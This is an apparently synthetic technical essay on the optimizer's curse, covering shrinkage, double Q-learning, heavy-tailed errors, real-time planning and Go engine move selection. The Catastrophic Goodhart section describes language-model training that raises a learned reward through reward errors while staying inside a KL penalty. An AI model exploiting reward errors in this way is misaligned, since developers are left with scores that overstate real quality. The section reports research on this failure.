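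## Why the action with the highest estimate tends to disappoint

Even when every estimate is right on average, the highest is usually too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were thinking of business studies in which consultants spend perhaps $50,000 estimating values that would cost millions to work out properly, but a planner with a tenth of a second per move has the same problem. Shrinkage and cautious penalties both guard against trusting an estimate because it is the highest.

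### The size of the effect

Let vᵢ be the true value of action i and xᵢ its estimate. The estimates are unbiased if, for fixed true values, each xᵢ would average vᵢ over many fresh attempts at estimating it. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that this isn't enough. Let i be the action with the highest estimate and j the action that is really best. Then xᵢ ≥ xⱼ and vᵢ ≤ vⱼ, so

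xᵢ − vᵢ ≥ xⱼ − vⱼ.

The right-hand side averages zero because the errors don't affect which action is really best. The left-hand side is the agent's disappointment, the estimate of the chosen action minus its true value. This disappointment must therefore average at least zero, and more than zero if the errors can change which action has the highest estimate.

The effect is easiest to measure when all the actions have the same true value and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment is then the average maximum of n standard normal draws:

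| Number of actions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected disappointment | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The average disappointment is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors. If that standard deviation were 4, an agent choosing among three such actions would overestimate the value of its choice by 3.4 on average.

Equal true values are the worst case. Smith and Winkler also considered three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with unit errors. Their paper understated the disappointment because of a mistake in a simulation, and these figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction:

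| Δ | Expected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Errors that the actions share cause less disappointment, because they raise or lower all the estimates together. If the errors are normal and every pair of actions has an error correlation of ρ, the disappointment is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

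### Searching more widely

Considering more actions can make a decision look better without improving it. In the table for equal values, increasing the number of actions from 10 to 100 raises the agent's highest estimate from 1.54 to 2.51 on average, but the action it chooses is still worth 0.

Usually some actions really are better than others, so part of the increase in the highest estimate is genuine. If true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 and errors have a standard deviation of 1, going from 10 actions to 100 raises the highest estimate from 1.72 to 2.80 and the true value of the chosen action from 0.34 to 0.56. Only a fifth of the apparent gain is real, and this fraction equals the weight w that shrinkage would give to each estimate.

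Considering more actions can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose the agent knows that one action is worth 1, and it estimates the values of ten others that are actually worth 0, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. At least one of the ten estimates exceeds 1 about 82% of the time, and an agent that trusts its estimates then chooses a worse action. With 100 others, this happens almost every time.

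Limited time makes the problem worse, since considering more actions leaves less time to evaluate each one. Suppose the result of a single simulation has a standard deviation of 1, and the agent divides 1,000 simulations evenly among equally good actions. With 10 actions, the expected disappointment is about 0.15. With 100 actions, each gets only 10 simulations, and the expected disappointment rises to about 0.79.

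### Choosing by posterior means

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to choose the action with the highest posterior mean. Let x stand for all the estimates together, and let mᵢ = E[vᵢ | x] be the posterior mean of action i. Once x is known, so is the choice, and therefore

E[vᵢ − mᵢ | x] = E[vᵢ | x] − mᵢ = 0

for the chosen action, just as for any other. Averaging over x leaves the expected disappointment at zero, however many actions the agent compares.

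The proof works because posterior means are correct on average for given estimates, which are what the agent knows when it chooses an action. An unbiased estimate is correct on average for a given true value, which the agent doesn't know.

However, the last step requires mᵢ to be the average that actually occurs. If the agent's prior is wrong, E[vᵢ | x] is one number and the agent's mᵢ is another. Here is how much this matters with ten actions whose true values really have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with unit errors:

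| Prior standard deviation the agent uses | Value it expects from its choice | Value it gets | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (raw estimates) | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 1.09 | 0.87 |
| 1 (correct) | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.09 | −0.65 |

A prior that is too wide leaves most of the curse in place, and one that is too narrow makes the agent pleasantly surprised.

The theorem doesn't show how to find the correct prior. It holds for any prior, provided the true values are drawn from it, so it guarantees only that an agent expects no disappointment according to its own prior. Ben-Haim asks where the distributions should come from, and readers raised the same objection to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post that recommends the Bayesian remedy. Even the overly wide prior in the table reduces the disappointment, so one reader was too pessimistic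 in complaining that the adjustment just produces new estimates with the old problem. But how much the adjustment helps depends on how good the prior is.

### Disappointment and bad choices

The agent in the last table gets 1.09 in every row because it chooses the same action every time. When all the actions have the same prior and the same normal error distribution, shrinkage moves every estimate towards the same mean by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. The action with the highest raw estimate is then still the best choice, even though that estimate is too high.

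The three options worth −1, 0 and 1 show the difference between an inflated estimate and a mistaken choice. The highest estimate is on average 0.22 above the value of the best option. The option the agent chooses is on average worth 0.32 less than the best, because the agent picks the wrong one 27% of the time. The average disappointment, 0.54, is the sum of the two. Correcting the inflation would make the agent's forecast more accurate, but only better estimates can reduce the 0.32 lost to wrong choices.

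An inflated forecast can still lead to a bad decision if the agent compares it with a value it knows accurately, like that of the action worth exactly 1. The inflation also matters when an agent must decide whether a plan is worth carrying out, or when it stops searching as soon as some action looks good enough.

Unequal errors affect the choice between actions. Suppose A and B are both worth 9, and the errors in their estimates have standard deviations of 1 and 4. An agent that picks the higher estimate chooses each action half the time. On average, it overestimates A by about 0.2 when it chooses A and B by about 3.1 when it chooses B. A high estimate is therefore much weaker evidence of high value for B than for A.

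One reader of the forum post illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on each box gives the number of coins plus the difference between two dice rolls. The dice for the first box have only one side, so its label of 50 is exact. The other nine boxes use 20-sided dice, and their labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box labelled 60 looks best, but each of these nine boxes holds 45 coins, fewer than the first.

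A chooser can estimate this fairly well from the labels. The nine labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of about 71.5, and the dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5. The contents of the boxes therefore seem to have a variance of only about 5, which gives each label a weight of about 0.07. The estimate for the box labelled 60 is then about 49.4 coins, slightly worse than the certain 50. Nine labels give only a rough idea of the spread, so that small difference is unreliable, but the calculation removes nearly all of the box's apparent 10-coin advantage.

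A hierarchical model learns its prior from a group of related estimates. Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from 2007 both used this kind of analysis, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of the 2007 paper. Hierarchical models partly answer the question of where priors come from, and they suit a search program that has scored thousands of similar positions.

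### Maxima backed up through many steps

A planner may take a maximum at every step as it looks ahead through a tree of possible outcomes. If the outcomes are equally good and the planner makes errors only at the frontier, taking the maximum at each step is the same as taking one maximum over the whole frontier. With two actions per state, looking 5 levels ahead reaches 32 frontier states and overestimates the root's value by about 2.1 standard deviations. Looking 10 levels ahead reaches 1,024 frontier states and raises the overestimate to about 3.2 standard deviations. In a two-player game, taking the minimum at the opponent's moves cancels some of this overestimate.

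The bias can grow much faster when each step adds new errors, as in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns the values of actions by trial. In the standard method, Q-learning, the agent takes an action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. It then updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ, between 0 and 1, again discounts later rewards. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a fitted function such as a neural network stores the Q-values with some error. If n actions are equally good and their errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε, the maximum is too high by

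c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

on average. With five actions and ε = 0.1, c is about 0.067. The update copies this excess into the value of the previous state, where the next maximum adds another.

Consider a robot that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing before that, with γ = 0.98. If it overestimates by c at every step, its values are:

| Steps from the goal | True value | Estimated value |
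|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.41 |

The estimates are now higher for states far from the goal than for states next to it, so the robot has no reason to approach the goal. Thrun and Schwartz showed that learning should be expected to fail this way whenever γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is 0.9375 here. They also considered a case where the robot has learned every later value exactly and overestimates only at the first step. Even then, with five actions and a path of 60 steps, ε must be below 0.0094, less than 1% of the final reward.

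Thrun and Schwartz tested this with a simulated robot that had to get around an obstacle, using six kinds of fitted function. With the best one, learning failed completely once γ reached 0.98. With a less successful one, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could be above 1. The calculation assumes that all actions are equally good at every step, which is nearly true in navigation, where many small movements lead to similar places. They expected much less bias in games, where a position usually has only a few good moves.

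### Double estimators

The bias arises because the agent uses the same estimates, errors included, to choose an action and to value it. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) separates these two steps. The agent divides its samples into two sets and estimates every action's value from each set. It chooses the action with the highest estimate from the first set, then values that action using the second. Because the second set had no part in the choice, its estimate of the chosen action's value is unbiased.

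Q-learning, however, needs the value of the best action, and the chosen action may not be the best. The double estimator is therefore too low on average whenever the agent might choose a worse action, and correct on average when all the actions are equally good. For the options worth −1, 0 and 1, a single set of estimates with unit errors overstates the best value by 0.22 on average, while two such sets understate it by 0.32. If the agent has to split its samples in half to get two sets, each set is noisier, so the agent chooses wrongly more often and the underestimate grows to about 0.46.

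Double Q-learning keeps two Q-functions and updates each using the other's value for the next action. Van Hasselt compared it with ordinary Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible bets that lose about 5 cents per dollar on average and one action that ends play for $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, ordinary Q-learning valued each $1 bet at more than $22. A different step-size schedule lowered this to about $9.60, while double Q-learning came close to the true values much sooner.

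In a second test, an agent crossed a small grid where each step gave a random reward of −12 or +10. Double Q-learning obtained much higher rewards than Q-learning, yet after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was not much closer to the truth. An underestimate can therefore harm the agent's choices less than an equally large overestimate. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) describes Double Q-learning as still the canonical remedy for overestimation in Q-learning.

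### Light and heavy tails

The results so far mostly assume that very large errors are rare. When they are more common, the action with the highest estimate can be worth less than one with a moderate estimate.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Normal errors have light tails. For an example of a heavy tail, take Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, where doubling a large error makes it about eight times less likely. Its standard deviation is √3. The table gives the posterior mean of an action when true values are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

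| Estimate | Posterior mean, normal error with standard deviation √3 | Posterior mean, heavy-tailed error with the same standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

With normal errors, an action's expected true value is a quarter of its estimate, however high the estimate is. With heavy-tailed errors, most errors are small, so an estimate of 3 is fairly reliable, but an estimate of 20 almost certainly comes from a huge error and indicates very little about the action's value. An agent choosing between these two actions should take the one with the estimate of 3, even though both estimates have the same error distribution. Shrinking them with the normal formula would still rank the other action first, because that formula always preserves the order of such estimates.

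Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general results of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. In their model, an agent picks at random among options whose estimates exceed a threshold, much as a quantilizer does, and the threshold rises without limit.

- **Heavy-tailed error.** The average true value of the chosen options falls back to the average of all options, so the selection achieves nothing. The proof assumes that error and true value are independent, that true values have a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than the errors, and that the errors meet a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed.
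- **Light-tailed error.** The average true value grows without limit. This proof also assumes independence, as well as errors whose tail falls faster than any exponential and true values with a finite mean and no upper bound.

Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to justify. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate is exact if the true value is outside the range from −1 to 1, and has a normal error with a variance of 4 if it is inside. The error is light-tailed and averages zero for every true value, but a very high estimate is far more likely to come from an ordinary option with a large error than from an excellent option with no error. As the threshold for selection rises, the average true value of the selected options approaches 1, because options near the top of the range need the smallest errors to pass.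 Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but in either case raising the threshold soon stops helping.

Their main concern was training language models. A developer trains a model to score highly on a learned reward, and adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This safeguard can fail if rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose a response's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Making 1% of responses score above 1,000 raises the average reward by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Making 1 response in 100,000 score above a million also raises the average by at least about 10, with a divergence of only about 0.0003. If the high scores come from errors in the reward, the training has added almost no real value.

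To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They used each model to score 30,000 random sequences of text fragments, and used one of them to score another 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The rewards looked light-tailed, though one result on random text was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but they are probably not independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence probably explains why other researchers saw true quality fall under strong optimisation against small reward models.

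### What each remedy needs to know

An agent can correct for the curse with shrinkage, a fresh estimate of the chosen action, or a penalty for uncertainty. They require different information:

| Remedy | What the agent must know | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | the prior, and the error distribution of each estimate | both the forecast and the choice |
| Fresh re-estimation | nothing about the prior or the size of the errors, but the new errors must be independent of the old | the forecast for the chosen action |
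| Penalty | the relative size of the errors, and how cautious to be | the choice, if noisy estimates are too high |

Re-estimation is the least demanding in theory. If the agent provisionally chooses B at 10.5 and runs a new, independent lookahead, the new estimate will average 9.3 under the prior with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2. But this takes time the agent could have used elsewhere, and if the agent then switches to whichever action now looks best, it is selecting on noise again. Re-estimation also does not correct the errors of a learned scoring function, because they recur in the new estimate.

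Setting a penalty correctly requires some of the same knowledge that shrinkage does. If the actions are equally good, an agent would have to subtract 1.54 standard errors from the highest of 10 estimates, or 2.51 from the highest of 100, to cancel the average inflation. If one action is clearly best, it would have to subtract almost nothing. When all the standard errors are equal, the subtraction doesn't change which action the agent chooses.

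Ben-Haim considers a cautious rule that doesn't use probabilities. The agent sets a minimum acceptable value and takes the action whose estimate can be too high by the most standard deviations without the true value falling below that minimum. With a minimum of 9, A's estimate can be too high by 1 standard deviation and B's by only 1.5/4, or about 0.4, so the agent takes A. With any minimum above about 9.83, the agent takes B, whose estimate is less certain, so the rule is cautious only when the minimum is low enough.

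*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares corrections for a similar problem, estimating the effect of the best treatment in a randomised experiment. In simulations, some based on data from an online testing platform, no method was best throughout. The raw estimate did best when the treatments' effects differed greatly. When the effects were similar, the best method was cross-fitting, which chooses a treatment using one part of the data and estimates its effect using another. An agent therefore has to know roughly how large the differences between its options are, relative to its estimation errors, before it can pick the right correction.

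## Whether beliefs about error are accurate and cheap enough

Shrinkage and expected regret both depend on how large the errors in an agent's estimates tend to be. The two-action example gives standard deviations of 1 and 4, but a real planner has to assume such values or learn them from data. Any time it spends on them reduces the time left for search.

Beliefs about error are well calibrated if the actual errors are as large as the beliefs imply. For example, if a planner assigns a normal error with a standard deviation of 4 to each of 1,000 estimates, about 680 of them should miss their true values by less than 4.

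The choice between A and B does not require much accuracy. With a prior mean of 9 and a prior standard deviation of 2, A has the higher posterior mean whenever B's error standard deviation is above about 1.87. A planner that assumes 4 therefore still makes the right choice if the correct figure is 2. Deciding when to stop requires more accuracy. If the planner assumes that both posterior standard deviations are half their real size, it calculates that learning B's exact value is worth 0.16, when it is really worth 0.49. It would then skip that computation if the time needed were worth 0.3, even though the computation would be worthwhile. The same mistake does no harm here under a fixed budget, because B still looks more uncertain than A.

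### Learning beliefs from solved problems

Nancy originally assumed that errors are normal and that their standard deviation grows with the estimated distance to the goal. Fickert and colleagues replaced this assumption with records from practice problems:

1. **Collect states.** A program solves practice problems from the same domain with weighted A\* and records every state it expands.
2. **Find true costs.** It then solves the problem optimally from each recorded state, which gives the true remaining cost h\*.
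3. **Group by heuristic value.** All the h\* values recorded for states with the same h form the belief for that h. If the records for h = 12 are 14, 14, 16 and 20, the belief has a mean of 16 and gives 14 a probability of one half.
4. **Look up.** During the search, Nancy uses the belief that matches each frontier state's h. If no practice state had that h, it takes the belief for the next lower value and shifts it by the difference.

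They tested this method in three planning domains: Blocksworld (stacking blocks), Transport (delivering packages) and Elevators (moving passengers between floors). They ran Transport both with its original action costs and with a cost of 1 for every action. The table gives the geometric mean of the solution costs on problems that every algorithm solved. "Persistent" versions keep to the plan towards the best state found so far.

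| Domain | Expansions per decision | LSS-LRTA\* | Original Nancy | Persistent, assumed beliefs | Persistent, learned beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100 | 46 | 67 | 33 | 38 |
| | 300 | 36 | 46 | 30 | 34 |
| | 1,000 | 30 | 44 | 32 | 27 |
| Transport | 100 | 631 | 1,116 | 615 | 496 |
| | 300 | 519 | 705 | 559 | 485 |
| | 1,000 | 499 | 607 | 567 | 422 |
| Transport, unit costs | 100 | 48 | 79 | 40 | 31 |
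| | 300 | 47 | 43 | 30 | 34 |
| | 1,000 | 35 | 36 | 29 | 27 |
| Elevators, unit costs | 100 | 50 | 55 | 35 | 39 |
| | 300 | 32 | 40 | 29 | 30 |
| | 1,000 | 34 | 31 | 27 | 26 |

In Transport with 100 expansions, persistence lowered the cost from 1,116 to 615, and the learned beliefs lowered it to 496, so persistence produced about four fifths of the improvement. Persistence also lowered the cost in all 12 settings, by 31% on average.

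The learned beliefs lowered the cost in seven settings and raised it in five, for an average reduction of about 5%. All of this reduction comes from Transport with its original costs, since the gains and losses nearly cancel in the other nine settings. However, learned beliefs made Nancy more dependable. With them, it beat LSS-LRTA\* in all 12 settings, compared with nine for persistent Nancy with assumed beliefs.

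Fickert and colleagues chose these domains because preliminary tests had shown Nancy doing poorly there, so the results may overstate how much learned beliefs help elsewhere. The data changed the average of each belief as well as its spread, whereas LSS-LRTA\* had no such correction to its heuristic. A version that used only the learned averages would have shown how much the uncertainty contributed.

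### Where assumed beliefs did better

On the ordinary 15-tile puzzle, where every move costs 1, learned beliefs did worse than assumed ones. Gu reports that they also did worse than LSS-LRTA\*. Fickert and colleagues suspect that researchers had shaped Nancy's assumptions around this popular puzzle, and that a smooth normal distribution may work better than an irregular one built from samples. In a version where moving a tile costs the number printed on it, learned beliefs did better than assumed ones at 300 or more expansions per decision.

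Gu found a similar split in two other domains. In the pancake puzzle, a player sorts a stack by repeatedly reversing its top part. The standard heuristic is very accurate there, and assumed beliefs did better than learned ones. In Racetrack, a player steers a car with inertia around a grid. Assumed and learned beliefs did about equally well there, though learned beliefs were ahead at the smallest budget.

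In *Real-time Planning as Data-driven Decision-making*, Fickert, Gu and colleagues examined the learned distributions. True costs varied more for a given h in Transport than in Blocksworld. In the 15-tile puzzle, the average true cost jumped at h = 4. One reason is that some positions with this value are four moves from the goal, while others are much further away. For example, h is 4 when two separate pairs of neighbouring tiles have swapped places, because each of the four tiles is one square from home. But tiles cannot pass through one another, so the solution is much longer than four moves.

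A single heuristic value cannot separate these cases. A jump like this could also mislead the search. If states with h = 3 were on average further from the goal than states with h = 4, Nancy would keep expanding the h = 4 states, even though it has to pass through h = 3 to reach the goal. Fickert and colleagues note that Nancy doesn't plan its computations far enough ahead to take this into account.

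They also cut the Blocksworld practice problems from 35 to 17. The distributions kept roughly the same shape but became narrower, so a planner with too few examples is likely to be overconfident. Collecting more examples can take a lot of computation, because each recorded state needs an optimal solution. For the puzzle with numbered costs, A\* with the usual heuristic could not find these solutions within reasonable time and memory, so the researchers had to build large tables of precomputed distances.

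### Errors that actions share

Even if an agent's belief about the error in each value estimate is accurate, it can miscalculate expected regret by treating the errors as independent. A Go program, for example, can overrate two moves for the same reason, and this shared error has little effect on how it ranks them.

For actions A and B, the posterior means are 9.8 and 9.3 and the posterior standard deviations are 0.89 and 1.79. The expected regret of choosing A depends on the correlation between the remaining errors:

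| Correlation | Standard deviation of the difference | Expected regret of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.37 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.22 |

An agent that assumes independence when the correlation is 0.9 overstates its expected regret by a factor of more than two, so it may compute for too long if it can decide when to stop.

Correlation also changes what a computation is worth. With a correlation of 0.5, learning A's exact value is worth nothing, because the estimates of A and B stay 0.5 apart whatever the agent learns about A. If A turns out to be 1 higher than expected, the agent should raise its estimate of B by 0.5 × 1.79/0.89, which is also 1. Assuming independence would give this computation a value of 0.16. Learning B exactly is worth 0.32, compared with 0.49 under independence.

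Nancy treats the errors under different actions as independent. Fickert and colleagues list this as one of the algorithm's simplifications, and using their learned beliefs doesn't remove it. The records give the distribution of true costs for each h separately, but they don't show whether the estimates for two actions available from the same state tend to be wrong together. To estimate that, a program would have to record the errors of neighbouring states in pairs.

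### Trials that share an estimate

Shared errors can also make an agent underestimate its uncertainty about a single action. In some forms of tree search, the result of a trial is its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The program averages these results and calculates the error of the average as though the trials were independent, even though all trials that reach the same next state share one estimate of its value.

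For example, an action might always lead to the same state. Its immediate reward has a standard deviation of 2, and the error in the next state's estimated value has a standard deviation of 0.5. After 100 trials, averaging has reduced the variance from the rewards to 4/100 = 0.04, but the 0.25 from the next state's estimate remains. The real error therefore has a standard deviation of √0.29, or about 0.54. The usual formula gives 0.2 because it measures only the variation in the rewards.

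Yue, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Variance Estimation for Q-Function Estimators in Finite-Horizon MDP Tree Search*, worked out the general case. If an action leads to state i with probability pᵢ, and the estimates V̂ᵢ for the next states are independent of one another and of the current trials, the variance of the action's estimated value after N trials is

Σ pᵢ² Var(V̂ᵢ) + (1/N)[R + T + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Var(V̂ᵢ)].

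Here R is the average variance of the immediate reward, and T is the variance from landing in different states. The usual formula includes only R and T. If the next states' estimates don't improve, the formula's result approaches zero as N grows, while the real variance approaches the first term. More trials usually improve those estimates too, but the formula's result can remain too low by the same proportion.

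Their correction estimates the first term and adds it to the usual formula. The program starts at the end of the tree, where there are no later values to estimate, and passes the variances back towards the root. It stores the rewards separately from the values of the next states, so it can apply an improved estimate to old trials without going through them again.

Yue and colleagues tested the correction in a search method that uses variances to decide which action to simulate next. In an inventory problem where the agent chose how many units to order, the corrected version found the best first order in 80% of runs after 5,000 simulations, while the uncorrected version needed 18,000 to reach that rate. The correction also helped in two harder inventory problems and in a simplified problem of matching kidney donors with patients.

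However, the corrected program also had better value estimates. The old one never updated the next-state values already in its averages. In a worked example from the paper, the old program's average for an action is 3.5 after a new trial, when it should be 3.9. The experiments changed both the variances and the averages, so they don't show how much either contributed. Yue and colleagues also compared the methods by number of simulations rather than by time, and the corrected update takes longer when an action can lead to many states.

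### Uncertainty from neural networks

A neural network that estimates values usually doesn't indicate how large its error is likely to be. A common remedy is to train several networks and use the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) tested ten networks on a simple curve-fitting task. The networks' predictions were very similar even in the gaps between clusters of training examples.

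One way to preserve disagreement is to add a different fixed random function to each network's output and train the network so that the sum, which is its prediction, fits the data. Near the training examples, each network learns to cancel its random function, so the predictions agree. Further away, the cancellation fails and the predictions differ. But the random functions usually added were nearly straight lines in this test, so data on both sides of a gap still determined the predictions inside it. Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced them with sums of random waves, which kept the uncertainty in the gaps. The typical wavelength determines how quickly uncertainty grows away from the data, so it acts as a prior that the developer must choose.

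Value learning creates another problem. Each update uses the estimated value of the next state, so the random functions act like false rewards. If the random function g is 0.3 at the current state and −0.4 at the next, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a step with no reward trains the network as if the reward were 0.99 × (−0.4) − 0.3, or about −0.70. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore trained separate networks to estimate the ordinary value, cancel the random function, and estimate the uncertainty passed back from later states. In a simulated task where a cart has to swing up a pole, this made the uncertainty estimates better at identifying unfamiliar states and more closely correlated with the actual errors.

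A high correlation doesn't make a belief well calibrated. If every stated standard deviation were a fifth of the right size, the correlation would be unchanged, but the agent would be badly overconfident. The method is also designed to make agents explore during training, not to help them choose cautiously. Exploration worked best when the program passed back only the size of each remaining error and ignored its sign, but that version no longer gives a distribution over values. Diaz-Bone and colleagues offer no guarantee of calibration and did not test the method on images.

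### Comparisons at equal time

Mitchell and colleagues' 2019 tests of Nancy gave each algorithm the same number of expansions rather than the same amount of time. Gu later recorded the processor time for each decision and compared solution costs against the 95th percentile of these times. An average would have hidden occasional slow decisions, and the maximum would have depended too much on chance delays in the computer. About one decision in 20 took longer than the reported time, so an agent with a hard deadline would need some margin.

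In the 15-tile puzzle with numbered costs, Nancy with 30 expansions per decision found solutions about as good as LSS-LRTA\* did with 300. Gu concludes that Nancy would do better on average than LSS-LRTA\* with a limit of 100 milliseconds per decision. In Racetrack, Nancy with assumed beliefs had beaten LSS-LRTA\* at equal expansions but lost at equal time. Nancy with learned beliefs still did well there, and its calculations were faster because it represented each belief with fewer possible values.

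Nancy's regret calculation helps explain the overhead. Before each expansion, the program repeats the calculation for every available action, each time comparing the current choice with every rival. With 100 values per belief, it goes through 4 × 3 × 10,000 = 120,000 pairs of values for four actions, and 720,000 for the nine actions in Racetrack. With 20 values per belief, nine actions require only 28,800 pairs.

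The program can avoid much of this work by keeping the values in order. It can then calculate the expected regret between two actions in a single pass through about 200 values instead of 10,000 pairs. If the beliefs are normal distributions, the formula for the value of a computation doesn't require even that pass. Gu's timings therefore apply to one implementation, as Gu acknowledges, and a faster one might have won in Racetrack.

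A simpler rule may also be enough. Interval estimation, which Leslie Kaelbling described in 1993, calculates a 95% interval for the cost of each action and expands under the action whose interval has the lowest lower bound. It still needs beliefs, but it replaces Nancy's regret calculation with one number per action. In the workshop paper by Fickert and colleagues, it performed about as well as Nancy at equal numbers of expansions. Nancy was slightly better on the tile and pancake puzzles, and interval estimation was perhaps slightly better in Racetrack.

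The same paper tested a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which was the best method in Racetrack at every budget but did poorly on the 15-tile puzzle, especially with numbered costs. On the pancake puzzle, most other methods beat it. Nancy and interval estimation were more consistent across domains.

### When a slower rule is worthwhile

Suppose a rule for choosing expansions doubles the time each one takes. To break even, it has to do as well with n expansions as a simpler search does with 2n. If the simpler search's excess cost over the optimum is proportional to n^(−a), doubling its expansions multiplies that excess by 2^(−a). With equal numbers of expansions, the slower rule must therefore reduce the excess to at most this fraction:

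| a | Largest excess at which the slower rule breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84% of the simpler search's |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 1 | 50% |

On the 15-tile puzzle with 1,000 expansions, Nancy's excess was 65% of that of a version that explored in A\* order. If excess is proportional to n^(-a), where n is the number of expansions, and each of Nancy's expansions took twice as long, Nancy would have the lower excess in the same time only if a were below about 0.62.

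The planning-domain results allow a rougher but more direct check. Interpolating between the costs of LSS-LRTA\* at 100 and 300 expansions gives an estimate of its cost at 200. The two persistent versions of Nancy would have to match that estimate with 100 expansions.

| Domain | LSS-LRTA\*, 200 expansions (estimated) | Nancy, assumed beliefs, 100 | Nancy, learned beliefs, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
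| Blocksworld | 40 | 33 | 38 |
| Transport | 560 | 615 | 496 |
| Transport, unit costs | 47 | 40 | 31 |
| Elevators, unit costs | 39 | 35 | 39 |

With assumed beliefs, Nancy would still win in three cases but lose in Transport with its original costs. With learned beliefs, it would win in three and roughly tie in Elevators. In Transport with its original costs, Nancy with learned beliefs and 100 expansions matched LSS-LRTA\* with 1,000 (496 and 499), so it would break even if each of its expansions took ten times as long. These figures leave out the time spent solving practice problems, which is worthwhile only if the agent will face many similar problems.

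A slower backup rule does worst where searching deeper is valuable. A rule that doubles the time per state halves the number of expansions, which removes about one level of lookahead if each state has two successors. In Pemberton and Korf's small tree, another level saved more than fifteen times as much as the better backup rule, so a rule that doubled the time per state would not have been worth using there.

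The overhead also depends on how long an expansion takes without the rule. If an expansion and the belief calculation each take 0.05 milliseconds, the rule doubles the time per expansion. If each expansion requires a 5-millisecond physics simulation, the same calculation adds 1%. With a = 0.5, the rule then has to reduce the excess cost by about 0.5% to break even.

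## Evidence from agents in use

A rule that saves time on benchmark problems may not make a deployed agent more reliable. Reliability can mean a good average result, a low rate of severe errors, a tolerable result in the worst few percent of cases, or sound behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. A method can improve one of these and harm another.

For example, suppose the agent choosing between A and B uses the wide prior, with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 10, and counts any value below 6 as a severe error.

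| Measure | Take A | Take B |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 9.99 | 10.29 |
| Chance of a value below 6 | 0.003% | 12% |
| Average of the worst 5% of cases | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Average value if the narrow prior is the right one | 9.80 | 9.30 |

B has the better average but does worse on the other three measures. The last row represents an unfamiliar problem, for which the agent's prior is wrong.

Severe errors are also harder to measure than average performance. An agent that makes a severe error once in 1,000 tasks has about a 96% chance of completing a 45-task test without one. Even an agent that makes one in 6% of tasks would do so about one time in 16.

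### How a Go engine picks its final move

Go engines provide useful evidence because many people use them, their developers publish the code, and every game has a clear result. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) call KataGo the strongest open-source Go program and note that amateurs and professionals use it widely for study.

KataGo uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search in which a neural network replaces the random trial games. Each playout descends the tree from the current position and adds one new position, and the network estimates that position's value. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for descending the tree. At each position, the program follows the move c with the highest

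V(c) + 1.1 P(c) √N / (1 + N(c)).

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions searched below c, P(c) is the probability the network gave the move before any search, N(c) is the number of playouts through c, and N is the total number of playouts through all moves at that position. Suppose N is 100. A move with an average value of 0.55, a probability of 0.5 and 70 playouts scores 0.63. A move with an average value of 0.50, a probability of 0.2 and 9 playouts scores 0.72, so the next playout follows the second move.

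When the search ends, engines of this kind traditionally play the move with the most playouts. This rule ignores moves with few playouts, whose averages are unreliable, but it reacts slowly when the search discovers a better move late. Choosing by lower confidence bound is a compromise. In this example, the values of single playouts have a standard deviation of 0.3:

| Move | Playouts | Average value | Standard error | Average minus two standard errors |
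|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 600 | 0.52 | 0.012 | 0.50 |
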